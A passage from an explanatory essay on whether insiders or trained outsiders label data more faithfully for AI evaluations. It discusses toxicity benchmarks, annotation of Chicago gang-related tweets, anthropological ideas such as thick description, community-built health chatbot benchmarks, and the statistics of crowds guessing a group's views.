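| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| LlamaCitizen | 75.2 | 71.8 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The accuracy figures also make the weakest tools look better than they were, because about 60% of the posts in the dataset are not toxic. A program that never flagged anything would score about 60%, slightly more than Perspective API did. The outsiders matched the insiders on 72.5% of the full dataset, better than any of the ten existing models did on the test set.

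Suvarna and colleagues report that Perspective API, OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard scored poorly on F1 because they missed so many toxic posts. They suggest that the tools' makers may have relied too much on outsiders' labels. That doesn't fit these errors, because outsiders mostly flagged too much, and a tool that had learned from them should do the same. A likelier reason is that ToxiGen's makers set out to collect implicit hate. A tool that reacts mainly to offensive words will miss implicit hate, such as a politely worded insult, and it can also flag a friendly use of a slur.

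A further experiment tested the value of insiders' labels more directly. The team trained the same Llama model on different sets of labels and scored each version against the insiders:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy against insiders (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3 |
| Outsiders' | 72.3 |
| Both groups' | 74.9 |
| Insiders' | 75.2 |

Training on outsiders' labels achieved most of the improvement. Insiders' labels added another 2.9 points, or about 19 of 669 posts. They beat the pooled labels by about two posts, a difference well within chance, which is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that pooling dilutes what insiders know. The results do suggest that an evaluator who can afford only a few insiders might do best to use them for the answer key and train the model on cheaper labels.

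### What the comparison leaves out

ModelCitizens is about the best design of its kind, but it answers a narrower question than whether outsiders can judge a community's norms.

The experiment's main limitation is that a machine wrote the posts. They are statements *about* one of the eight groups, not things that members say to each other, so they can hardly test how people judge reclaimed language, which Suvarna and colleagues give as a reason for building the dataset. If outsiders make most of their mistakes when judging what insiders say to each other, as with the greeting in the gay men's forum, the experiment probably understates the problem.

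Insider status also depended on the identities that Prolific users declared. Self-declaration is probably the only reasonable way to establish that someone is Jewish or gay but, like Kumar and colleagues' filters, it doesn't select people who share a community's norms. The insiders also weren't representative of their groups, since 90% of the Jewish insiders were men and 93% of the insiders for posts about women were Christian.

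The insiders and outsiders were all American crowdworkers on the same platform, with similar pay and, presumably, similar habits. This helps isolate the effect of identity, but it doesn't show how a moderator in another country would have labeled the material, or how Prolific users' judgments compare with those of group members who would never sign up for paid rating tasks. Those judgments may differ, since the crowdworkers in Sen and colleagues' experiment behaved like a separate community.

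What the labels mean depends most on how the question was worded. Raters saw a question that began "Based on your opinion" and asked how toxic, offensive or harmful a comment was to, for example, the LGBTQ+ community. This asks partly for the rater's own judgment and partly for a guess about the group's. A lesbian rater could answer it by noticing her own reaction, while a straight rater had to estimate how other people would react. So outsiders who rate comments as more harmful than insiders do may be overestimating how easily the group takes offense, rather than being more easily offended themselves. Goyal and colleagues asked all three pools about toxicity in general, which may be one reason the pools' averages were closer together.

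### Studies that find little or no effect

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, compared men's and women's labels in four datasets, which covered emotion in news headlines, similarity between words, sentiment in posts, and whether a writer believed a given claim. They shuffled the raters' genders up to 10,000 times and checked whether the real gap between men and women was larger than the gaps in the shuffled data. It was larger only for sentiment, where men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often. Women agreed with other women no more than they agreed with men.

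Biester and colleagues rightly warn against generalizing from this. The headlines and word pairs mostly have nothing to do with gender, the sentiment posts were about age, and only three men and three women labeled one of the datasets.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people would label comments for toxicity. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared the results with those from randomly assigned groups. The real groups did not make the predictions more accurate than the random ones did. For women, for example, the average score was 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones.

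Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Demographics*, a larger experiment with a newer model. They combined five datasets with a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 to predict an individual's label from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an arbitrary ID number for that person.

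Demographics made a person's labels somewhat easier to predict if the model had already seen other labels by that person, though the ID number helped much more. They made almost no difference for people new to the model. The gains from demographics went mainly to people with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data shared. If only one rater is a 60-year-old Asian man with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, and the model can use it to predict his labels from those it has already seen. Demographics helped little or not at all for people with common profiles.

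These results depend on the particular models tested, and a better model might find patterns that Llama 3 missed. All the raters in both experiments lived in the United States, and the categories were coarse. Still, the results suggest that a person's judgment is hard to predict from a few demographic categories.

### How both results can be true

The results differ partly because the experiments tested different things. A woman is an insider for a post about women but not for an email about a meeting. Orlikowski and colleagues themselves said in 2023 that they would expect demographics to help more in datasets about the groups in question. An average over thousands of unrelated items will mostly reflect cases in which nobody is an insider.

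A clear difference between insiders and outsiders may help little in predicting one person's label. Suppose 60% of insiders and 45% of outsiders find a post toxic, a gap that is easy to detect with enough raters. If the two groups are equally large, the best guess without knowing a person's group is "toxic", which is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the group raises this to 57.5%. If the figures were 80% and 65%, knowing the group would not improve the guess, because "toxic" would be the best guess for everyone.

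This is the ecological fallacy in the title of the 2023 paper, the error of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Averages can also hide differences between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale, with identical averages. The men all chose the second or third point, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive.

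Another study compared whole groups, using three of the five datasets in which Orlikowski and colleagues had found demographics nearly useless for predicting how new individuals would rate. When 23 language models rated the texts without being told whose view to take, their ratings were generally closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Groups can therefore differ even in data where demographics predict individual ratings poorly.

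For an evaluator, the group-level difference usually matters most, because an answer key records a group's verdict and not an individual's. If 60% of insiders and 45% of outsiders find the post toxic, a panel of three insiders would call it toxic by majority about 65% of the time, and a panel of three outsiders about 43% of the time. With panels this small, the label depends heavily on chance. With 500 raters on each side, the insiders would almost certainly record "toxic" and the outsiders "not toxic". Hiring more outsiders therefore gives the evaluator a very reliable measurement of what outsiders think, but it doesn't close the gap between the groups.

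## What do insiders know that trained outsiders miss?

Training may close only part of the gap between outsiders and insiders. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, based mainly at Columbia University, studied tweets from young people in Chicago who had ties to gangs. They compared the labels of two local people, hired as "domain experts", with those of two social work students who had trained for the task. The students' labels closely matched the experts' for grief and drug use, but the students missed most of what the experts called aggression.

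### Two local experts and two students

The team wanted to detect aggression and grief online so that outreach workers could step in before a quarrel turned violent. It collected 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users, starting from the contacts of Gakirah Barnes, a teenager who called herself a gang member and died in 2014. Raters decided whether each tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use.

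A violence prevention organization in Chicago chose the two experts: a Black man in his early 20s from the community and a Black woman in her late 20s who was one of the organization's outreach workers. The researchers showed them how to use the software but did not define the three labels because they wanted to learn how the experts understood the labels.

The students were women in their early 20s, one Black and one White, who had worked with young people of color. Their training had five steps:

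1. The trainers gave them an overview of the area, including its geography, its gangs and their rivalries, and figures on violence. This drew on what local experts had told the team.
2. The trainers explained the annotator's role, the purpose of the work and the ethics of reading marginalized people's tweets. The students also considered how they themselves stood in relation to the people they would be reading.
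3. The students learned the labeling software and the method built into it, Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM).
4. They spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users without interacting with them, then met the trainer to discuss what they had noticed and what they had missed.
5. They labeled 100 practice tweets, and the trainer checked these for serious mistakes.

CASM slows the rater down by having them interpret each post twice. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The rater first interprets the post without any context, which exposes their assumptions. They then look up unfamiliar words, emojis and hashtags, and examine the author, the author's contacts, any offline events the post mentions and how other people responded. Finally, they compare the two interpretations and write down the evidence for the later one. A student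 using CASM on the greeting in the gay men's forum might start with "hateful", notice that the regulars replied warmly, and change the label.

The local experts needed no such procedure and labeled the whole set within about 48 hours. The results were as follows, where a correlation of 1 means that two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
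|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the students' merged labels and the experts' | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Share of tweets each student flagged | 2.9%, 4.8% | 15.9%, 15.3% | 11.7%, 17.2% |
| Share of tweets each expert flagged | 13.4%, 20.3% | 18.6%, 11.8% | 12.6%, 12.3% |

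The students disagreed with each other about aggression on 5.7% of tweets, while the experts disagreed on 13.4%. The students' correlation was still lower because they used the label so rarely. The published percentages imply that only about 18 tweets were flagged for aggression by both students, compared with about 188 for the experts.

By the same arithmetic, at least one expert saw aggression in about 436 tweets, and at least one student saw it in only a quarter of those. When a student did flag a tweet, an expert agreed about 84% of the time. So the students missed most of the aggression the experts saw, but rarely saw aggression where the experts saw none. Because the students flagged far fewer tweets, the correlation could not have risen above about 0.48 even if the experts had agreed with every student flag.

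### What the experts saw

To find out why the labels differed, a researcher interviewed each expert for 30 to 45 minutes about 40 tweets. The experts had recognized things in the images that meant little to the students. One picture showed a handmade card, and an expert knew that people make and send such cards from prison, so she labeled the tweet as loss. Another showed drawn faces, which both experts immediately recognized as local rappers who had been killed. Both also thought that a house with people lined up outside was a place that sold drugs.

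Insiders and trained outsiders disagreed about aggression mostly in tweets with hand gestures, which by a rough calculation made up about 240 of the 350 or so disagreements. "Throwing up" a gang's sign claims a connection with the gang, while "throwing down" the same sign insults it. The two groups disagreed on roughly 42% of the 572 tweets with gestures, compared with 19% of all tweets.

A gesture did not make the students significantly more likely to see aggression, and they did not disagree about gestures more than usual. They did disagree about handguns, which anyone can recognize as a possible threat. Checking only whether the students agreed would have shown a problem with guns and none with gestures. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more annotators without local knowledge would probably not have revealed the problem with gestures.

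Local knowledge probably mattered so much less for loss because people express grief in ways that a stranger can follow, such as naming a dead friend or writing that they miss someone. The prison card and the drawn rappers are exceptions, but Patton and colleagues say such clues were infrequent. The students' merged labels for loss matched the experts' merged labels better than the two experts matched each other. One expert flagged loss much more often than the other, and merging the labels evened this out, so the closer match doesn't mean that the students understood grief better.

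The students sometimes applied the substance use label too readily. When a picture showed a joint and the groups disagreed, the students had almost always applied the label and the experts had not. The experts may have thought a joint in someone's hand was too ordinary to be what the tweet was about.

### Was it knowledge or caution?

Differences in knowledge may not fully explain why the experts flagged more aggression than the students did. The two groups could have understood a gesture in the same way and still disagreed about whether it was bad enough to flag. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts flagged more because missing a threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, whereas for a student in New York it would be a minor inconvenience. The students may also have hesitated to call young Black people aggressive for fear of reinforcing a stereotype.

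The interviews and the results for gestures are good evidence that knowledge explains some of the difference. It is hard to say how much, because the groups also had different instructions. The students learned a method that required them to consider alternative meanings, while the experts used their own idea of aggression. In a fairer test, all four raters would have answered two questions about each tweet: what the person is doing, and whether it counts as aggression.

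Each group had only two raters, so it is also hard to tell group differences from individual ones. One expert flagged 50% more tweets than the other. But even the expert who flagged fewer tweets flagged nearly three times as many as the student who flagged more, which would be surprising if local knowledge and local stakes made no difference. The experts also admitted that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident, and nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they had meant.

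Insiders sometimes see less aggression than outsiders do. Frey and colleagues discuss an example from an earlier stage of the project, which involved different experts. The author of a tweet seems to deny killing someone's friend. An outsider could easily think the tweet referred to a real killing, but the experts recognized a lyric by Lil Durk, a Chicago rapper. Without their help, the team would have labeled many quoted lyrics as aggression. All Tech Is Human's *Mitigating AI Harms on Marginalized Populations*, a summary of a discussion with Patton, adds that young people of color on the project taught the researchers to consider whether an angry post expressed grief.

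### What insiders can teach

Frey and colleagues hired two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs and lived in Chicago neighborhoods with high rates of violence. The researchers expected them to explain tweets, but at first the men often left out the most useful information. They saw what they knew as just how they got around their neighborhood and talked to people, not as expertise, and they couldn't tell which parts a researcher in New York would not know.

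The team solved this by having the experts annotate tweets alongside people unfamiliar with gang life, whose mistakes and questions presumably showed the experts what needed explaining. An evaluator who only gives an insider a form with a comment box could easily miss the same information.

Some of what the experts then explained was a code that outsiders could learn. An emoji of clapping hands can stand for shooting someone, because "clap" means "shoot". Someone who is "lacking" has been caught off guard or without a gun. After reading enough of these explanations, a student worked out the meaning of a tweet that no expert had interpreted. The tweet warned that anyone could be shot and that no one should go out unarmed.

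The experts also knew about particular people, places and events. In one tweet, the author wrote about smoking "Jay", which looks like an ordinary remark about marijuana. The experts knew that Jay was a rival gang member whom the author had allegedly killed, and that naming the drug after him was a way to insult his gang and boast about his death. A glossary could explain the general practice, but new names would have to be added after every killing. Frey and colleagues say they had to keep going back to the experts because conflicts between gangs shifted constantly.

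The first pair of experts began by interpreting 185 tweets. Their explanations helped the team build a program that identifies parts of speech. The program reached 89.8% accuracy on the Chicago tweets, compared with 81.5% for an existing program made for Twitter in general. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the experts, because the team also designed the new program for this kind of language.

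Later, two students labeled each tweet, and when they disagreed, an expert or a member of the research team decided between them. This uses the experts' time efficiently, but the later study makes it obvious that both students can miss the gesture, in which case they agree and nobody sends the tweet to an expert. Frey and colleagues partly guarded against this by having the experts keep labeling a random sample.

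Another way to choose tweets for experts is to predict where they will disagree with students. Patton and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to do this using what was visible in the image, such as a gesture or a gun. After only 50 tweets, its F1 score was about 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for a baseline that used how common disagreement was. An evaluator could have insiders and outsiders both label a small set, then use the insiders' remaining time on the kinds of item where the two groups are likely to disagree.

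### Seeing a gesture and knowing what it means

The Chicago experts gave what anthropologists call a *thick description*. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, explains the term with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of three boys who each quickly close their right eye. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, and the third is imitating the winker to make fun of him. A camera would record the same movement each time. A *thin description* includes only that movement, while a thick description includes what the boy is doing, which depends on a code he shares with other people.

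The gang signs are a close parallel. A thin description of the photograph is that a young man is pointing his fingers at the ground, and a thick description is that he is insulting a rival gang. Annotators in the Chicago study gave every image a thin description by marking which of nine things it showed, including handguns, tattoos, money and hand gestures, so signs thrown up and signs thrown down were both labeled "hand gesture".

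Outsiders also give thick descriptions, but they may get the meaning wrong. Geertz retells a story from Morocco in 1912 about a Jewish trader named Cohen, whom raiders had robbed. Under the local rules, Cohen was entitled to several times the value of his stolen goods. He went to the raiders' territory with an allied sheikh and armed men, and after long talks the two sides settled on 500 sheep. When he brought the sheep home, the French officers who had recently occupied the area did not believe his account. They decided he was spying for rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

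The French knew about the custom and had banned the pact between Cohen and the sheikh, though a captain had told Cohen unofficially that he could go. But they could not believe that he had really collected his sheep this way. Geertz attributes the outcome to a clash between Jewish, Berber and French ways of interpreting events. Something similar may have happened in Chicago, where the students became more likely than the experts to label a tweet as substance use when its photo showed a handgun, even though a gun is not a drug. Patton and colleagues attribute this to what a gun in a picture of young Black people meant to the students.

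Linguists and anthropologists draw a related distinction between *etic* accounts, which use categories that an observer can apply to any group, and *emic* accounts, which use the distinctions that matter to the group's members. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words in the 1950s from "phonetic" and "phonemic". A phonetician can measure the puff of air after the "p" in "pin", which is missing after the "p" in "spin". English speakers hear both as the same sound, but in Hindi the difference can change one word into another.

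A benchmark usually needs etic categories, such as "toxic, from 1 to 5", because the evaluator wants to compare groups on the same scale. These categories cause trouble when they merge things that members keep apart, as "hand gesture" did. "Contains a slur" merges affectionate greetings with attacks, which the forum's regulars would never confuse. More careful labeling doesn't help, since all the labels can already be correct.

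An evaluator might ask insiders to write down all their distinctions and give outsiders the list. Geertz discusses an influential proposal of this kind by the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who defined a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to behave acceptably there. On this view, an anthropologist should try to write out the rules that would let a stranger pass for a native. Annotation guidelines are written with much the same aim. Geertz objects to treating culture as something inside people's heads. He thinks meaning is public, like the wink, and that working it out is more like reading a difficult manuscript than applying a set of rules.

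If Geertz is right that culture is a public code, outsiders have some hope of understanding it even though they didn't grow up with it, but they may have to spend a long time reading it.

### How close can an outsider get?

Sociologists have disagreed about whether an outsider must learn to do what insiders do. Harold Garfinkel, who founded the study of how people make everyday activities orderly and understandable to each other, held that researchers must be ordinarily competent in the practice they describe. He called this the unique adequacy requirement. Someone who wants to explain how mathematicians prove theorems, for example, should be able to follow and produce a proof. Otherwise they will describe what is visible from outside, such as people writing on a blackboard, and miss what makes the writing mathematics.

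This standard would be hard to apply to the Chicago tweets, because a university should not ask its students to join a gang. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who study scientific expertise, offer a more practical one. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they separate *contributory expertise*, the ability to do something, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it as fluently as the people who do it. After many years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, Collins could discuss their work in depth but could not have done it himself. Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with imitation games, in which a judge questions a member and an outsider and tries to tell which is which.

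On their account, people acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long period. The Chicago students spent a week watching 20 people and were not supposed to speak to them. They could learn that a phrase was common, but they could not try it out and learn from people's reactions whether they had used it correctly. A longer stay might have taught them more. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* (Stuart, Riley and Pourreza, 2020) combined fieldwork with a computer analysis of tweets from 18 gang territories in Chicago, which is closer to what Collins did.

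By this distinction, the Chicago experts may also have been different kinds of insiders. The men in the earlier study had been in gangs, but the outreach worker in the later one may never have been in one and may have learned about gangs from the people she worked with and lived near. She was an insider in the community, but perhaps only an interactional expert on its gangs. If so, her labels are evidence that an outsider to a practice can learn to interpret it well, given years of contact and a strong reason to get it right.

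*Standpoint theory*, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s on, offers a reason fluency may not be enough. It holds that a person's position in society affects what they can notice, and that people with less power sometimes understand a social arrangement better than those who benefit from it. A servant has to learn the household's habits to keep the job, while the employer can get by without knowing much about the servant's life. In 1986, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women who worked in White families' homes and saw how those families lived but did not belong to them. She called this position "the outsider within".

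Standpoint theorists describe a standpoint as something people achieve by reflecting on their situation, often together. They generally don't claim that belonging to a group makes someone right about it. The two young men in the earlier Chicago study fit this description well, since they had the relevant experience but could explain it only after comparing their readings with other people's. The theory also fits Patton and colleagues' suggestion about stakes. Someone who might be shot has more reason to learn what a downward sign means than someone who will never meet the person making it.

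### Merton on insiders and outsiders

The best-known attempt to settle the question is *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), by the sociologist Robert Merton. He was responding to calls for a "black social science", which he took as typical of claims based on sex, age, religion or nationality. He noticed that such claims become more common during social conflict, when groups grow more self-conscious and trust each other less.

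What he called the Insider doctrine has two versions. In the strong version, only members of a group can understand it. In the weaker one, members have an advantage, but outsiders can acquire the same knowledge with more effort and a greater risk of error. The argument for both is that people absorb a group's symbols and feelings by growing up in it, which outside researchers have not done. The Chicago findings support the weaker version, because outsiders did learn what the clapping hands meant, though only after someone told them.

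Merton's main argument against the strong version is that everyone belongs to more than one group. Each person has a *status set*, a collection of positions such as woman, Catholic, nurse and Chicagoan. If only Black scholars can understand Black Americans, then by the same reasoning only Black women can understand Black women, and only young Black women from Chicago can understand others like themselves. Carried far enough, this reasoning implies that people can understand only those almost identical to them. It would also prevent Black scholars from studying White society, which few supporters of the doctrine wanted.

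This argument is strong against the claim that insiders have exclusive knowledge, but much weaker against the claim that they have an advantage. An evaluator can accept that everyone has many statuses and still think that one matters most for a given question, as being a regular does for the greeting in the forum.

Merton also considered the opposite view, the Outsider doctrine, which holds that strangers understand a group better because they have no loyalties in it. He drew on the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who had written that a stranger is freer from the group's habits and commitments. A stranger finds odd what members find normal, so asks questions that members would not think to ask. A regular who has used the slur as a greeting for ten years may have stopped noticing that newcomers go quiet when they hear it.

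The Outsider doctrine fails for the same reason as the Insider doctrine, since someone detached from one group has loyalties to others. The Chicago students were not neutral about aggression if they were anxious to avoid a racist stereotype. Merton concluded that insiders and outsiders produce better knowledge by exchanging what they know. Frey and colleagues' first step is a small example, because it took people who didn't know the neighborhood to bring out what the experts knew. Patton and colleagues similarly credit the students with making the team think harder about the ethics of the work.

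### Evaluations designed with communities

Some recent AI evaluations involve insiders while the evaluator is still deciding what to measure. For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka on AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. Each participant wrote prompts based on their own experience, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and then commented on the pictures a model produced, so every participant was an insider for the items they judged. The researchers deliberately left "good" undefined, and participants met afterwards in four-hour workshops to discuss what a good picture would be.

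The participants used at least five standards. One was correctness. For example, a model drew Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower wrongly, an error an outsider could check against a photograph. Participants also asked whether something expected was missing, whether details belonged to their own region or a neighboring one, and whether the parts of a picture made sense together. A participant from India rejected a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, because nobody would do that there. Lastly, they considered what a picture implied. Some Pakistani men have beards, but a set of pictures in which every man has one repeats a foreign stereotype.

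Only the first of these standards is easy to put in a rubric. When the researchers asked participants to explain what was wrong with a picture, several could only say that there was "a vibe" or "an energy". Such answers don't give evaluators the written reasons they may want, and they are too vague to use in guidelines for training outsiders. The participants were not necessarily right every time, either. A feeling that something is off could come from long experience or from personal taste, and one person's report isn't enough to tell which.

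The participants were candid about the limits of their knowledge. In the Pakistani workshop, one person described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, including contests where people knock eggs together. Another had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. A third said he would judge pictures of Africa through his own biases about it. Discussion in workshops can fill gaps like these, but the result depends on which members attend.

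Qadri and colleagues did not ask outsiders to judge the same pictures, so their study shows what insiders notice but not how much of it outsiders would miss. The participants expected foreigners to mistake stereotypes for accurate pictures. Hall and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that annotators from outside a region were more likely than locals to accept exaggerated or stereotypical images of it as representative.

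In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tried to make a community-based evaluation large enough to compare models. Their benchmark, Samiksha, tests health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They first interviewed five Indian civil society organizations that work on health, then paid 15 native speakers to write 810 questions about the topics that came up. Two of these would be unlikely to appear on a medical exam: how to change gynecologists without awkwardness when the current one tells the patient's mother everything, and whether someone with low blood pressure can fast for the Hindu festival of Shivratri.

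Three language models answered the questions, and 23 native speakers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Twelve of the raters had also written questions. Two models, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rated the same answers using the same criteria. The model judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other, but only about 0.13 with the human scores.

| Criterion | GPT-4o and humans | Sarvam-M and humans |
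|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.158 | 0.113 |
| Helpfulness | 0.086 | 0.021 |

The model judges gave nearly everything a high score, while the human scores varied much more. Hamna and colleagues conclude that people noticed missing information, subtle errors and awkward language that the models did not detect. The low figure for helpfulness is especially interesting because whether an answer helps depends on a person's family, money and access to clinics, and a rater in India is better placed than a model to take these into account.

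But human scores also vary when raters are careless or interpret the scale differently, which limits how closely any judge can match them, and the main text doesn't report how well two human raters agreed. If two humans' ratings had a correlation of 0.25, even a judge that predicted the average human rating perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with one person's ratings. Noise alone would lower that to 0.13 only if the correlation between two humans' ratings were about 0.02, or almost zero. So the models probably did miss something that the raters shared, though 0.13 may exaggerate how much. Both judges are also older models, and newer ones might do better.

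The comparison was less discouraging when the judges chose between two answers. People and models agreed that Llama 3.1 was the worst of the three systems, but people preferred Qwen3 while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. If the raters' preferences are the standard, a developer who relied on GPT-4o would have been right to reject Llama 3.1 but wrong to rank Sarvam-M first.

It is not certain that the people who wrote the questions should count as insiders. They were between 19 and 36, nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They shared a language and a country with the pregnant women, tuberculosis patients and rural families whom the organizations serve, but perhaps not much of their daily life. The raters also said they found accuracy hard to judge. They could tell whether an answer was clear and suited to an Indian household, but knowing whether papaya leaves help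 against dengue takes medical training, so Hamna and colleagues want experts to judge accuracy and safety with a separate rubric.

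## Who best predicts what a group will say: a member, an outsider or a model?

If a straight man guesses that 80% of a forum's regulars would accept the greeting with the slur, researchers can ask the regulars and see how far off he was. They can check a regular's guess or a model's the same way. Perspective-taking is therefore measurable, and several teams have compared how well members, outsiders and models do it.

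### Passing as a member

In an older test, the imitation game mentioned earlier, an outsider tries to pass for a member of a group. Harry Collins developed the game with colleagues at Cardiff University. The judge, who also belongs to the group, types questions to the member and the outsider without seeing them. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares it to a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person.

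A judge who can only guess will still be right about half the time, so Collins and his colleagues measure how far judges beat guessing. Their identification ratio is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, divided by the number of games. An "unsure" answer counts as neither right nor wrong. A ratio near 1 means the judges caught almost every pretender, and a ratio near 0 means the pretenders passed.

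Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes early games in which the researchers tested whether people could pick out a color-blind person just by talking about color. Color-blind people mostly passed as people with normal color vision, but people with normal vision who pretended to be color-blind usually failed. Games with blind and sighted people showed the same pattern.

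This is probably because color-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about red and green, while most people with normal vision have hardly ever heard a color-blind person describe choosing clothes or reading a map. Members of a minority generally hear far more of the majority's talk than the majority hears of theirs. If the same holds for the forum, a gay man could pass as straight more easily than a straight man could pass as one of the forum's regulars.

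Collins also played the game himself in 2006, when he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field. Nine physicists in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. He had first interviewed scientists in the field in 1972, according to *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). He calls this kind of fluency interactional expertise, and very few annotators could acquire it for a single project.

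Members can also be poor judges. In *The imitation game*, the journalist Reisz (2017) recalls that he confidently misjudged which of two respondents was a man and which was a woman pretending to be one.

For an evaluator, the game's main weakness is that it tests only whether someone can give an answer that a member might give. A woman who passes as a man may not know whether 30% or 70% of men share the opinion she has just expressed, and the man she is imitating may not know either.

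### When members misjudge their own group

Members should have an advantage in guessing what other members think, but they tend to see each other's behavior and not each other's doubts. The Oregon landlords described earlier were an example of this pluralistic ignorance. In the classic study, *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Prentice and Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with campus drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, the students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and the average student's at about 7.

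The two figures can't both be right, because the students who answered were a sample of the students they were describing. Presumably they had all seen each other drinking cheerfully at parties and had kept their own reservations to themselves. In a further study, male students' attitudes moved over the term toward what they wrongly believed was the norm, while women's did not.

Some students may have understated their comfort on a researcher's questionnaire, which would exaggerate the gap. But the misperception seems to have affected how much students drank. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) told new students about it in group discussions. Months later, these students reported drinking less than others whose discussions had been about individual decisions.

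A model trained on what people write could pick up the same mistakes. Most people support action on climate change, but they widely underestimate how many others do. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) found that models could predict how much support people think there is, which is different from predicting the support itself. An evaluator who asks a model what a forum's members "think" of a greeting should therefore specify whether the answer should describe the members' private opinions or their beliefs about each other's opinions.

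### Scoring guesses against members' verdicts

*Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people predict private verdicts. The study used 120 comments from social networks, half about women and half about men, with equal numbers that a model had rated low, medium and high for toxicity. In the first stage, 546 people labeled comments on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". Each comment received about 54 verdicts from women and 54 from men.

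The target was the group's mean verdict (f\* in the earlier notation), here the percentage of women or of men who called a comment toxic or very toxic. Then 258 people who had not taken part in the first stage estimated these percentages, some for one gender and some for both.

When everyone cost the same to hire, guesses about a group's views were less accurate than estimates from members' own judgments at every budget. For example, ten women's own judgments gave a better estimate of what women thought than ten people's guesses about women. The guesses varied less from person to person but were more biased. People underestimated how many would object to the toxic comments and overestimated how many would object to the harmless ones. They were less biased when guessing about their own gender. Asking them about both genders at once also reduced the bias, perhaps because it made them think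 about how the two might differ.

If one member costs as much as ten outsiders and the evaluator can afford only one member, ten outsiders' guesses give a better estimate than that member's verdict. Duan and colleagues got the best results on a small budget by combining outsiders' guesses with members' verdicts. Their algorithm estimates each outsider's usual error on toxic and on harmless comments, subtracts it, and adjusts the result using one to three members' verdicts.

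### Why more guessers don't remove the error

Amin and colleagues extended this experiment and worked out why a crowd of guessers stops improving. Suppose k people each guess f\* for the same comment. Guess i can be written as

guess_i = f\* + μ + r_i,

where μ is the average error that people of this kind make, and r_i is how far person i departs from that average. Let V be the variance of r_i, and let γ be the correlation between any two people's departures.

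Averaging the k guesses does nothing to μ, because everyone's guess contains it. The variance of the average is made up of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

Only the last part shrinks as the evaluator hires more people. The middle part, γV, comes from mistakes that the members of a panel happen to share, for example because they all saw the same news story that week. A larger panel of the same kind would share them too.

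In an invented example, 90% of women find a comment toxic, while perspective-takers guess 65% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.25 between guessers. Their squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance they share is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, and the remaining variance, averaged over k guessers, is 0.03/k. The mean squared error is therefore 0.1025 for one guesser and 0.0755 for ten, and it can't fall below 0.0725 however many are added.

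A woman giving her own verdict answers either 0 or 1. She is a very noisy guide to what 90% of women think, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but if the evaluator picks women at random there is no bias, and the error falls to 0.009 with ten of them. Now add a model that answers 76% on average with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Its error is 0.14² + 0.05² = 0.0221, almost the same as that of four women. Taking square roots turns these figures into typical errors in percentage points:

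| Who answers | 1 answer | 4 answers | 10 answers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
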